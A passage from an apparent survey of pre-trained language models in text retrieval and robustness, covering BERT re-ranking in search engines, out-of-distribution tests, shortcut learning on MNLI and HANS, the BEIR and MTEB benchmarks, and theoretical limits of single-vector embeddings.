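The last option takes about one second, and a smaller cross-encoder would be even faster. This is why search systems commonly retrieve candidates with a fast method and re-rank them with a slower one. An index can also skip most of the passages, which makes retrieval faster than the table shows.

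Dense retrieval does much of its computation before anyone searches. Karpukhin and colleagues needed 8.8 hours on eight GPUs to encode their 21 million passages and another 8.5 hours to build the index. Building a BM25 index for the same text took 30 minutes.

### How much comes from pre-training?

These results show that systems built on BERT beat BM25, but they don't isolate the effect of pre-training. Nogueira and Cho compared BERT with networks of other designs. The dense retriever learned from labelled questions, while BM25 had only two constants to tune. Neither team trained BERT's network from random weights for comparison.

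Chang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-training Tasks for Embedding-based Large-scale Retrieval*, did make that comparison. They gave the same 12-layer dense retriever three different starting points and fine-tuned each one on the same labels. The retriever had to find the exact sentence and passage that answered a question from Natural Questions, among 239,000 candidates. The table shows how often it ranked them in the top ten:

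| Starting point | About 740 labelled questions | About 3,700 | About 59,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.3% | 1.4% | 25.4% |
| Masked language modelling | 0.8% | 4.9% | 49.5% |
| Paragraph-level pre-training | 55.0% | 63.0% | 75.9% |
| BM25, for comparison | 15.4% | 15.5% | 15.0% |

Paragraph-level pre-training is also self-supervised. The model learns to match a sentence with the passage it came from, another passage in the same Wikipedia article, or a passage in an article that links to that one. Matching sentences with their own passages provided most of the benefit. These results are good evidence that pre-training reduces the need for labels and improves accuracy even when labels are plentiful, as long as the pre-training task resembles the downstream one.

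The weak results of masked language modelling are hard to reconcile with the finding that 1,000 questions were enough to train Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever. Their retriever learned from wrong answers that were harder to tell from the right ones. BERT's next-sentence task had also trained the CLS embedding to compare two passages, whereas predicting hidden words does not train that embedding directly. Either factor could help explain the difference, but neither paper tests them.

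Competitions between research groups give a broader but less controlled comparison. In TREC, an evaluation series run by the US standards agency NIST, assessors judged the results only after the groups had submitted them. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) reports 75 entries from 15 groups. On passage ranking, the best entry with a large pre-trained model scored 37% higher than the best traditional entry on NDCG@10, a measure that rewards putting the most relevant results first, and the best other neural entry scored 24% higher. The groups also used different networks and training methods, so the gap between 24% and 37% does not isolate the effect of pre-training.

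Later rounds made this clearer. Mitra and Zamani (2021) report in *Improving Transformer-Kernel Ranking Model Using Conformer and Query Term Independence* that a ranker without large-scale pre-training beat two-thirds of the pre-trained entries in 2020. By 2022, the best pre-trained entry led the best traditional one by 125% on the passage task. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) warns against comparing percentages across years and suggests that harder test queries may have widened the gap.

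Most of this evidence comes from MS MARCO and the TREC tests built on it, a limitation that *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (Rau and Kamps, 2022) points out. *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (Qiao and Liu, 2019) found that BERT's pre-training suited the task less well on an older TREC collection of web documents. Search on new subjects brings further problems.

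A recent experiment compares different pre-trained models under equal conditions. Morand, Vast and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders*, fine-tuned nine encoders in six ways, three times each. These are the NDCG@10 scores on MS MARCO with a contrastive loss:

| Encoder | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, a compressed model | 33 million | 46.9 |
| BERT base | 110 million | 46.5 |
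| ELECTRA | 110 million | 47.7 |
| RoBERTa base | 125 million | 46.1 |
| Encoder by Weller and colleagues | 150 million | 47.8 |
| DeBERTaV3 base | 184 million | 47.4 |

RoBERTa's improved pre-training had clearly raised its GLUE scores, but it brought no advantage here. Across all the tests, BERT was not significantly worse than the best encoders. However, Morand and colleagues chose their training settings using BERT and MiniLM, which may have favoured those two models.

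The fine-tuning method mattered more than the choice among these encoders. BERT scored 43.4 when it judged each passage separately, as in Nogueira and Cho's method, and 46.5 with the contrastive loss and harder wrong answers. But scores collapsed when Morand and colleagues used even harder wrong answers, drawn from another retriever's top 50 passages instead of its top 500, probably because many of the top 50 were relevant but had no label.

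### Google, Bing and other search engines

Google announced on 25 October 2019 that it was adding BERT to its search engine (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*). According to Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before*, BERT would help the engine better understand one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Google also used it to select featured snippets, the short answers above the results.

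One of Google's examples is "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The old system returned pages for US citizens travelling to Brazil, while the new one took account of the word "to". Google also admitted that BERT failed on "what state is south of Nebraska", for which its best guess was a community called South Nebraska.

Microsoft's *Bing delivers its largest improvement in search experience using Azure GPUs* (2019) says that Bing had begun using large transformers earlier, in April 2019, and now applied them to every query worldwide. To keep the cost down, Microsoft used a three-layer BERT trained to imitate a larger model. On 20 CPU cores, it took 77 milliseconds per text, or 13 texts a second. After Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA rewrote it for GPUs, it processed 64 texts in 6 milliseconds, or over 10,000 a second. Bing used more than 2,000 GPU machines to run the model over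 a million times a second.

These claims come from company announcements. Google says it did a lot of testing and calls the change its biggest leap in five years, and Microsoft calls its own change Bing's largest quality improvement of the past year. Neither announcement gives a measured effect on users, such as the result of a live test in which only some users get the new system. The "one in ten" figure is the share of searches that BERT was meant to help, and it does not measure how much their results improved.

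Yiding Liu and colleagues (2021) described the pre-trained retrieval model in the search engine of Baidu, the Chinese search company, and tested it on both stored queries and live traffic. They reported that it helped especially with rare queries.

Search engines have continued to use BERT's descendants. Microsoft's later post *Bing delivers more contextualized search using quantized transformer inference* says that transformers had spread across Bing and now answered questions in more than 100 languages. In September 2025, the US judge Amit Mehta, ruling on remedies in the antitrust case against Google, described RankEmbedBERT, a Google ranking model that learns from search logs and human ratings.

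Researchers still favour encoders for re-ranking at scale, although much larger decoders can now do the same job. Morand and colleagues consider encoders the most practical choice for systems with heavy traffic because they outperform decoders of the same size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls cross-encoders perhaps the most successful fast decision-making models in commercial use.

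## Tests on text unlike the training data, from 2020

Most of the results so far come from test data much like the training data. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested whether pre-training also helps under distribution shift, using seven datasets. They created the shifts by splitting a dataset according to where its text came from, or by pairing two similar datasets:

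| Data | Task | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Is a film review positive? | Short reviews by critics, long reviews by the public |
| Yelp | Is a restaurant review positive? | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants |
| Amazon | How many stars did the reviewer give? | Five kinds of clothing, music, films |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | Two sets of captions, two sets of news sentences |
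| ReCoRD | Answer a question about a news article | CNN, Daily Mail |
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply another? | Telephone calls, letters, face-to-face talk |

Hendrycks and colleagues compared BERT, RoBERTa and two smaller relatives of BERT with older models. The older models included a bag of words, which ignores word order, and two kinds of network that read word2vec or GloVe word vectors: LSTMs and convolutional networks, which look for patterns in short runs of words. They trained each model on text from one source, then tested it on text from that source and from another.

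### How much accuracy the models lost

In each cell below, the first score is for the familiar source and the second for the new one:

| Trained on, then tested on | LSTM, word2vec | Convolutional, GloVe | BERT base | BERT large | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, IMDb | 87.5, 78.0 | 84.8, 81.0 | 91.9, 87.5 | 93.6, 88.3 | 95.6, 92.8 |
| IMDb, SST-2 | 89.9, 63.7 | 91.0, 80.0 | 91.8, 87.6 | 92.9, 88.6 | 94.3, 91.0 |
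| Image captions, video captions | 75.7, 38.3 | 81.8, 57.8 | 91.8, 89.5 | 92.8, 90.5 | 94.2, 94.3 |
| Video captions, image captions | 85.9, 45.6 | 87.4, 51.9 | 92.4, 85.8 | 93.9, 86.8 | 94.9, 90.4 |
| Headlines, other news sentences | 66.2, −1.9 | 69.6, 10.9 | 87.0, 69.9 | 88.3, 63.6 | 91.3, 75.5 |
| Other news sentences, headlines | 46.7, 10.3 | 46.2, 30.6 | 78.8, 73.0 | 81.6, 71.7 | 86.8, 83.9 |

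(The film-review scores are accuracies in per cent, and the others are correlations multiplied by 100.)

The pre-trained transformers were more accurate on every new source, and their accuracy usually fell less. One exception is the move from SST-2 to IMDb, where the convolutional network lost 3.8 points and BERT base lost 4.4. But IMDb is an easier test than SST-2 for the convolutional network, which scores 91.0% on it after training on IMDb. On the IMDb test, training on SST-2 instead of IMDb lowered the network's accuracy by 10.0 points and BERT base's by 4.3.

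The same correction makes the ReCoRD results less impressive. When trained on CNN articles, BERT base scored 53.2% on CNN and 46.7% on the Daily Mail. But it scored only 48.2% on the Daily Mail when trained on Daily Mail articles, so the shift itself lowered its score by about 1.5 points, roughly the same as the 1.1 points for an older question-answering model.

Some shifts were mild. On Yelp, BERT base never lost more than 2.0 points, while a model that averaged GloVe vectors lost up to 9.9. After training on MNLI's telephone calls, BERT base scored 81.4% on telephone calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. On Amazon, it performed well when the reviews changed between men's and women's clothing, but badly when they changed from baby clothing to music.

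Larger models were not always more robust. BERT large's score fell 24.7 points from headlines to other news sentences, while BERT base's fell 17.1 and ended higher. Compressing a model could also make it less robust. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, lost 10.2 points from CNN to the Daily Mail, compared with 6.6 for BERT base.

RoBERTa held up better than BERT large. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this partly to RoBERTa's larger and more varied training text, though its longer training may also have helped.

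They also tested whether a film-review classifier becomes less confident when its input isn't a film review. When the confidence threshold was set to catch 95% of these other texts, BERT base wrongly flagged 33% of real reviews and RoBERTa 43%. The LSTM with word2vec flagged 92%, hardly better than guessing.

The older models also used word vectors learned from unlabelled text, so these experiments do not compare pre-training with no pre-training. Their networks were different too. GloVe's vectors were learned from about 840 billion tokens, far more than BERT's 3 billion, so the amount of text alone cannot explain BERT's advantage.

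### Wrong labels and noisy text

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, reached a less favourable conclusion with a different test. They flipped some of the training labels in SST-2 and IMDb and left the test labels correct:

| Model | Accuracy, no labels flipped | Accuracy, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa large | 94.9 | 88.7 |
| BERT large | 93.7 | 88.0 |
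| BERT base | 91.4 | 80.4 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 90.8 | 72.9 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 86.3 | 82.9 |
| Bag of words | 85.6 | 64.7 |
| Sum of word2vec vectors | 80.8 | 80.5 |

Their measure of robustness favours a model whose accuracy changes little as the share of flipped labels changes, however accurate it is. The sum of word vectors therefore ranked first, although both large transformers were about eight points more accurate with 30% of the labels flipped. The measure also penalises high initial accuracy. When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information and every model scores about 50%, so a model that starts at 95% loses more accuracy than one that starts at 81%.

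In their summary, Mishra and colleagues give the transformers' average with 30% flipped as 80.4%, but that is BERT base's score alone. The three transformers average 85.7%. BERT base's score still shows a weakness, since it is lower than the LSTM's.

*Beyond Clean Text* (2026) tested how well models find events in Bangla news containing spelling and speech-recognition errors. Encoders were more accurate than generative language models on clean text, but lost more accuracy when the text was noisy. The multilingual encoder XLM-R large lost 11.4 points on average. Adding noisy examples to the training data narrowed the gap considerably.

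### Shortcuts in MNLI

A model can also score well on MNLI for bad reasons. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs in which the first sentence contains all the words of the second and implies it, and only 261 in which it contains them but does not imply it. A model that always answers "implies" when the words overlap will usually be right. Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs, and in half of them one of three such shortcuts gives the wrong answer:

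| Shortcut: assume the first sentence implies | First sentence | Second sentence, not implied |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Any complete clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

On HANS, BERT base was nearly always right where the shortcut worked and far below chance where it didn't. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, and online workers averaged 76%, with similar scores whether or not the shortcut worked.

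When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs like those in HANS to the MNLI training data, BERT did very well on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. So BERT could learn the right rule, but MNLI contained too few examples that required it. The improvement extended only partly to kinds of sentences missing from the added pairs.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, supplied the comparison that Hendrycks and colleagues lacked, by training BERT base from random weights as well. They also used PAWS, a test of question pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. The models had trained on MNLI for HANS and on the Quora questions (QQP) for PAWS:

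| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, random weights | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pre-training and larger model size both helped on HANS, but neither reliably helped on PAWS. Longer fine-tuning also helped on HANS. BERT base had scored 53.8% there in earlier work, but its accuracy kept rising for about ten passes through the data, while its MNLI accuracy levelled off after three.

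Tu and colleagues traced the gain on HANS to training examples that contradict the shortcut. They counted 727 clear ones in MNLI. They removed such examples in order, starting with the greatest word overlap, and most pre-trained models fell to near chance on HANS once 6.4% of the data, well over ten thousand examples, was gone. Removing as many random examples did not cause a similar drop. The removed examples far outnumber the 727, so the gain does not depend on those alone, but the result suggests that pre-training helps a model learn from rare cases in the labelled data, and helps much less when those cases are missing.

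Models probably need more examples for PAWS than for HANS. When trained on examples from the test's own source, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 examples.

### Why pre-training helps

One explanation is that pre-trained weights are a better place to start. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT large on four GLUE tasks and trained the same network from random weights. They then plotted the training loss around the starting weights θ₀:

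f(α, β) = loss(θ₀ + αδ₁ + βδ₂)

Here δ₁ is the change in the weights from training on the task, and δ₂ is the change from training on another task. Fine-tuned BERT ended in a wide region of low loss, while the network trained from scratch ended in a narrow one. The loss on new data has a slightly different shape from the loss on training data, and in a wide region this difference raises the loss only a little.

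Fine-tuning was also faster, taking 3 to 5 passes through the data compared with 8 to 16 for training from scratch. But the networks trained from scratch often did worse on new examples even when their training loss was similar, so faster training cannot fully explain the advantage of pre-training. Erhan and colleagues had found the same with digits. The width of the low-loss region is weaker evidence, because the plots show only two of some 340 million directions.

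Hao and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from resetting some layers to their pre-trained values after fine-tuning. Resetting the lowest eight of the 24 layers changed MNLI accuracy from 86.5% to 86.7%, so those layers were already usable before fine-tuning. Resetting the top eight cut accuracy to 32.9%. Fine-tuning from pre-trained weights can still fail. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020), some runs got stuck at a high training loss.

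Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, proposed that a pre-trained model needs adjusting in only a few dimensions. Instead of tuning all D weights, they tuned a short list of d numbers and used a fixed random projection P to spread them over the whole network:

θ = θ₀ + P(z), where z has d numbers and θ has D

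They looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy. For example, if full fine-tuning gives 85%, the target is 76.5%.

| Model | Numbers needed for MRPC | Numbers needed for QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa large | 207 | 774 |

The target is less demanding than it sounds, because always answering "same" already gives 68% accuracy on MRPC. Still, 207 numbers leave little room to memorise some 3,700 labels. Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa base from scratch and measured d on six tasks every 10,000 updates. The value of d fell throughout pre-training, and lower values were associated with better accuracy on new examples and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

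They derived limits on that gap which depend on d rather than the total number of weights. These limits apply to models tuned in the restricted way, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight. A low d also describes how well pre-training has prepared a model, but does not explain where that preparation comes from.

The more familiar explanation is that the model carries over knowledge from a huge corpus. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, tested this by removing the corpus. They pre-trained a model on the text of the downstream training set alone, then fine-tuned it on the same examples with their labels. The table gives some of their results for a small ELECTRA, an encoder with 14 million parameters that learns to spot replaced words:

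| Dataset | Text in training set | No pre-training | Pre-trained on that text | Pre-trained on books and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG) | 27MB | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| QQP | 43MB | 82.9 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| MNLI | 65MB | 65.5 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| Yahoo question topics | 461MB | 61.9 | 65.3 | 64.6 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 19MB | 15.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 |
| Choosing the next event (SWAG) | 22MB | 27.6 | 60.6 | 73.8 |

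Pre-training on the downstream text gave better results than pre-training on books and Wikipedia on seven of ten classification datasets with ELECTRA, and on five with RoBERTa base. An ELECTRA pre-trained only on the Yahoo questions scored 79.5 on GLUE, against 79.4 for the standard one. Outside knowledge cannot explain these gains, so much of the benefit must come from the training task itself.

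The large corpus did matter for question answering and everyday reasoning. On SWAG, RoBERTa base scored 28.0% without pre-training, 45.2% after pre-training on the task's own text and 70.4% after pre-training on books and Wikipedia. Krishna and colleagues note that GPT-3's success without fine-tuning clearly suggests some transfer of knowledge. Their training and test examples came from the same sources, so a large, varied corpus may still be what protects a model when test text differs from training text, as RoBERTa's results hint.

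### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The early findings hold only in part for newer models. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) found that high accuracy on one test unlike the training data is a poor guide to accuracy on another. They fine-tuned decoders with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 examples and tested them on seven other datasets, all with two possible answers. After training on MNLI, the largest OLMo 2 model scored 87.4% on MNLI, 61.5% on HANS and 66.9% on PAWS. The largest model in the older OPT family scored 89.0%, 59.3% and 48.6%. After controlling for accuracy on the training dataset, they found that accuracy on one test correlated positively with accuracy on another for some models and negatively for others.

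Pre-trained models can even perform worse than simple ones. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), a pre-trained transformer beat a linear classifier at detecting fake news when the test articles were a random sample. It did much worse than the linear model on new topics, but still performed well on articles from a different period. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports a similar problem with RoBERTa, which matches or beats specialised detectors of AI-written text on the benchmark it was trained on but does much worse on others, even after training on several benchmarks at once.

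Better pre-training seems to weaken shortcuts without removing them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model suggest suspicious patterns in MNLI, such as the word "never", then edit each pattern out without changing the right answer. If the classifier's prediction changed, it had relied on the pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, checked for shortcuts in eight large language models by deleting all the nouns from the test sentences. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that survived:

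share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI, where chance is 33.3%, and about 73% without nouns, so it kept 72% of its margin over chance. The seven language models that answered without first writing out their reasoning kept 36% to 70% of their margins on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose annotators wrote questions to fool strong models. The eighth, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers and kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%).

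The models might have remembered MNLI from their training text, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested them on 368 new items. When they removed the nouns, all eight models kept more accuracy on new items in MNLI's style than on items written to avoid its known cues. In the seven models they tested further, removing small words such as "not" reversed this advantage, which suggests that the models relied on shortcuts, not memory. But with nothing removed, every model scored 93% to 98% on the items written to avoid cues. Current models can evidently draw these inferences properly, though they also use shortcuts when a dataset contains them.

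## Search on unfamiliar subjects, from 2021

BERT's successes in search came mostly from MS MARCO and from questions about Wikipedia, where the models had trained on queries much like the test queries. A hospital or law firm that wants to search its own documents usually has no labelled queries to train on. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *BEIR*, tested what happens then. They ran ten search systems, most of them trained on MS MARCO, on 18 other datasets without any labelled examples from those datasets. (One system broke the rule slightly. The dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues had trained on Natural Questions, which is among the 18.)

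### The BEIR benchmark

The datasets cover nine tasks, such as finding biomedical papers, evidence for or against a claim, duplicate questions and counter-arguments. The smallest collection has 3,600 documents and the largest 15 million.

BEIR measures search quality with nDCG@10. Each relevant document in the top ten adds 1/log₂(rank + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the highest total possible. Suppose a query has two relevant documents, and a system ranks them first and third. The total is 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂4 = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A perfect ranking would put them first and second, for a total of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the system's score is 1.5/1.63 = 0.92, or 92 out of 100. In datasets that grade relevance, more relevant documents add more to the total.

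The table shows some of the scores. DPR is the retriever built by Karpukhin and colleagues, and ANCE and TAS-B are dense retrievers trained on MS MARCO. The re-ranker is a small cross-encoder that reorders BM25's top 100 results.

| Dataset | BM25 | DPR | ANCE | TAS-B | ColBERT | BM25 and re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, for comparison | 22.8 | 17.7 | 38.8 | 40.8 | 40.1 | 41.3 |
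| Covid-19 papers (TREC-COVID) | 65.6 | 33.2 | 65.4 | 48.1 | 67.7 | 75.7 |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 46.5 | 12.7 | 30.6 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 52.3 |
| Financial questions (FiQA) | 23.6 | 11.2 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 34.7 |
| Arguments on disputed questions (Touché) | 36.7 | 13.1 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 20.2 | 27.1 |
| Duplicate questions (Quora) | 78.9 | 24.8 | 85.2 | 83.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| Average difference from BM25, 18 datasets | | −47.7% | −7.4% | −2.8% | +2.5% | +11% |

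TAS-B beat BM25 by 18 points on MS MARCO but lost to it on 10 of the 18 new datasets. The re-ranker beat BM25 on 16 of the 18, all except Touché and a dataset whose queries are whole arguments of nearly 200 words. Both are very different from anything in MS MARCO.

### Why dense retrievers failed

A dense retriever must position each text correctly without using the text it will be compared with. If its training didn't cover a subject's vocabulary, it may place two papers on different genes close together, whereas BM25 can still match an unfamiliar gene name. A cross-encoder reads the query and document together, so it can also match unfamiliar words directly. Thakur and colleagues think this kind of comparison is important for handling new subjects, and ColBERT, which compares texts token by token, fits that explanation.

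Training also biased dense retrievers toward documents of certain lengths. On the Covid-19 papers, the median length of the top results was 10 words for TAS-B and 160 for ANCE. Thakur and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' loss functions.

Part of the failure came from the labels. Nobody can judge every document for every query, so annotators judge the documents that existing systems find, and the benchmark counts the rest as irrelevant. Those systems often match words, so the labels can favour word-matching systems such as BM25. On the Covid-19 papers, annotators had never seen 31.8% of TAS-B's top-ten results, compared with 6.4% of BM25's. Thakur and colleagues judged the missing documents themselves, without knowing which system had found them. The score of ANCE, a dense retriever, rose from 65.4 to 73.5, while BM25's rose only from 65.6 to 66.8. But DPR reached only 44.5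 and TAS-B 55.5, both still well below BM25.

### Training on pairs that nobody labelled

One remedy is to train a model to match texts on far more subjects than labelled data can cover. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021) introduced Contriever, a search model trained without any queries. Its training treats two stretches of the same document as a matching pair and stretches of other documents as wrong answers. Contriever beat BM25 on 11 of 15 BEIR datasets in recall@100, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 100 results.

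Contriever was less good at ranking relevant documents than at finding them. *Unsupervised Dense Retrieval with Relevance-Aware Contrastive Pre-Training* (2023) improved on Contriever but still found BM25 a strong competitor on nDCG@10. The same paper reports that Contriever put an answer in its top 20 results for 67.8% of the questions in Natural Questions. That is about halfway between the scores Karpukhin and colleagues reported for BM25 and for DPR, which learned from labelled questions.

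E5, from *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022), trains on pairs that people on the web have already made, such as a question and its reply. These resemble a query and its answer more closely than two stretches of one document do. According to *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024), E5's developers collected 1.3 billion such pairs and filtered them down to 270 million. After training on these pairs, E5 averages 51.6 on the six BEIR datasets for which its paper gives scores at this stage. In the BEIR results, BM25 averages 44.3 on the same six and scores lower than E5 on each.

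E5 takes its wrong answers from the same batch of 32,000 pairs. When the developers added another 32,000 from earlier batches, the average fell to 43.3, perhaps because an older version of the model had produced their embeddings.

### Larger encoders and embeddings from decoders

*Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021) tested whether size alone would help. Its retriever, GTR, came in four sizes, from about 110 million parameters to 4.8 billion. These are some of its recall@100 scores:

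| Dataset | BM25 | Smallest GTR | Largest GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions (FiQA) | 53.9 | 67.0 | 78.0 |
| Questions that need two documents (HotpotQA) | 74.0 | 67.6 | 75.2 |
| News (TREC-NEWS) | 42.2 | 47.5 | 54.4 |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 71.4 | 44.1 | 48.3 |
| Tweets (Signal-1M) | 37.0 | 26.3 | 26.8 |
| Covid-19 papers (TREC-COVID) | 49.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 |

Larger models did much better on finance and news, but hardly any better on tweets or Covid-19 papers. BM25's large leads on BioASQ and Signal-1M are hard to interpret because the makers of both datasets used word matching to choose which documents to label.

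Developers later turned to GPT-style decoders, which were already large and had been trained on far more text. As in GPT's fine-tuning, the last token's final embedding usually represents the whole text, and contrastive training then adapts the model for search. Many of these models also take an instruction that defines what counts as a match. *Recent advances in text embedding* describes one training mixture that includes 500,000 examples written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 150,000 different instructions.

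The gain shows on BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions require reasoning and often share few words with the right documents. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on part of it. On new questions, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, built on a decoder with 4 billion parameters, found 24.5% of the relevant documents, and the small encoder DistilBERT found 14.8%. Size probably explains much of the gap, since the encoders of Weller, Ricci and colleagues slightly outperformed decoders of the same size.

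### MTEB and the meaning of "zero-shot"

The main leaderboard for embedding models is now MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Its original English version has 56 datasets and seven types of task, including retrieval, clustering and classification. Many of its retrieval datasets came from BEIR, so it has some of the same problems, as *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) points out. The second release covers over 1,000 combinations of task and language in more than 250 languages, according to *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026).

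Small models now do well on MTEB. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a Google model, released in October, that puts text, images and sound into one embedding space. On MTEB's code tasks, it beats every model with fewer than 4 billion parameters and comes within 2 points of the leader, a far larger model. Among smaller models, only two beat it on multilingual text and one on English, and all of them specialise in text. Its English score is slightly lower than its predecessor's.

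Differences near the top of the leaderboard mean little. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports only marginal gaps between the more than 400 models on it, and suggests that either the benchmark is saturated or developers are overfitting their models to it.

Developers also no longer consistently follow BEIR's rule against training on its test datasets. For example, *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) lists Natural Questions, HotpotQA, FEVER and Quora, all BEIR datasets, among its fine-tuning data. The resulting score measures accuracy on familiar data, which BEIR was designed to avoid, even though a dataset's training questions do not reveal the answers to its test questions. Test questions can also end up in the pre-training text, as they did with GPT-3, and *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) warns that nobody can fully rule this out, even for models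 whose developers disclose their data. The AIR-Bench benchmark keeps its test answers hidden, which at least prevents direct training on them.

### What a single embedding cannot return

Better training may not fix everything, because the number of values in an embedding limits which sets of documents a search can return together. Suppose each embedding has two values and, as in most embedding models, is scaled to length 1. Every text is then a point on a circle, and the best matches for a query are the documents nearest to it around the circle. If four documents sit around the circle in the order A, B, C, D, a query can return any two neighbors as its top two results. No query can return A and C, because any arc that contains both also contains B or D. With three values, the four documents can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a query halfway between any two will return them.

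Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general limit. Suppose that every set of k documents out of n must be the top result for some query, and that the documents in the set must outscore all others by at least 2γ. The number of dimensions d, meaning the numbers in each embedding, must then satisfy

d ≥ ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

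In the proof, queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points can be that far from one another in d dimensions. With a million documents and a gap of 0.2, sets of 100 need at least 425 dimensions and sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

The number of dimensions required can be higher than the formula gives. For the four documents above, the formula gives ln 6/ln 11 = 0.75, which rounds up to one dimension, but three are necessary. When Weller and colleagues let a computer place the vectors freely, without a language model, it needed more than 18 dimensions to return every pair from 100 documents, while the formula gives 4.

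The LIMIT dataset tests real models on 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like. Each of its 1,000 queries is for the people who like a particular thing, and exactly two people match. The queries cover almost every pair among 46 people. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right people in their top 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. When the search was limited to those 46 people, E5-Mistral, a decoder-based model with 4,096 dimensions, found 29.5% of the right people in its top two results, compared with 83.5% for a ColBERT-style model and 97.8% for BM25.

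This test is easy for BM25 because the queries and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words for the things people like with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%.

### Is the number of dimensions really the problem?

LIMIT's own results suggest that the model had enough dimensions to represent the right answers but failed to learn a rule for placing new questions correctly. Freely placed vectors can represent all pairs of the 46 people in 12 dimensions. With 32 dimensions, a model trained on the test questions found 98.4% of the right people in its top ten, but training on similar questions never raised this above 2.8%.

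*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) showed that the number of dimensions needed grows slowly with the number of documents. If the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents can be arbitrarily small, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of k documents, or five for pairs, regardless of the total number of documents. Such small gaps would be useless in practice, because the slightest change to a text could reverse the ranking. For the largest possible gap, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k × ln(n/k), where n is the total number of documents. With sets of ten, going from a million documents to a billion raises it by only about 60%.

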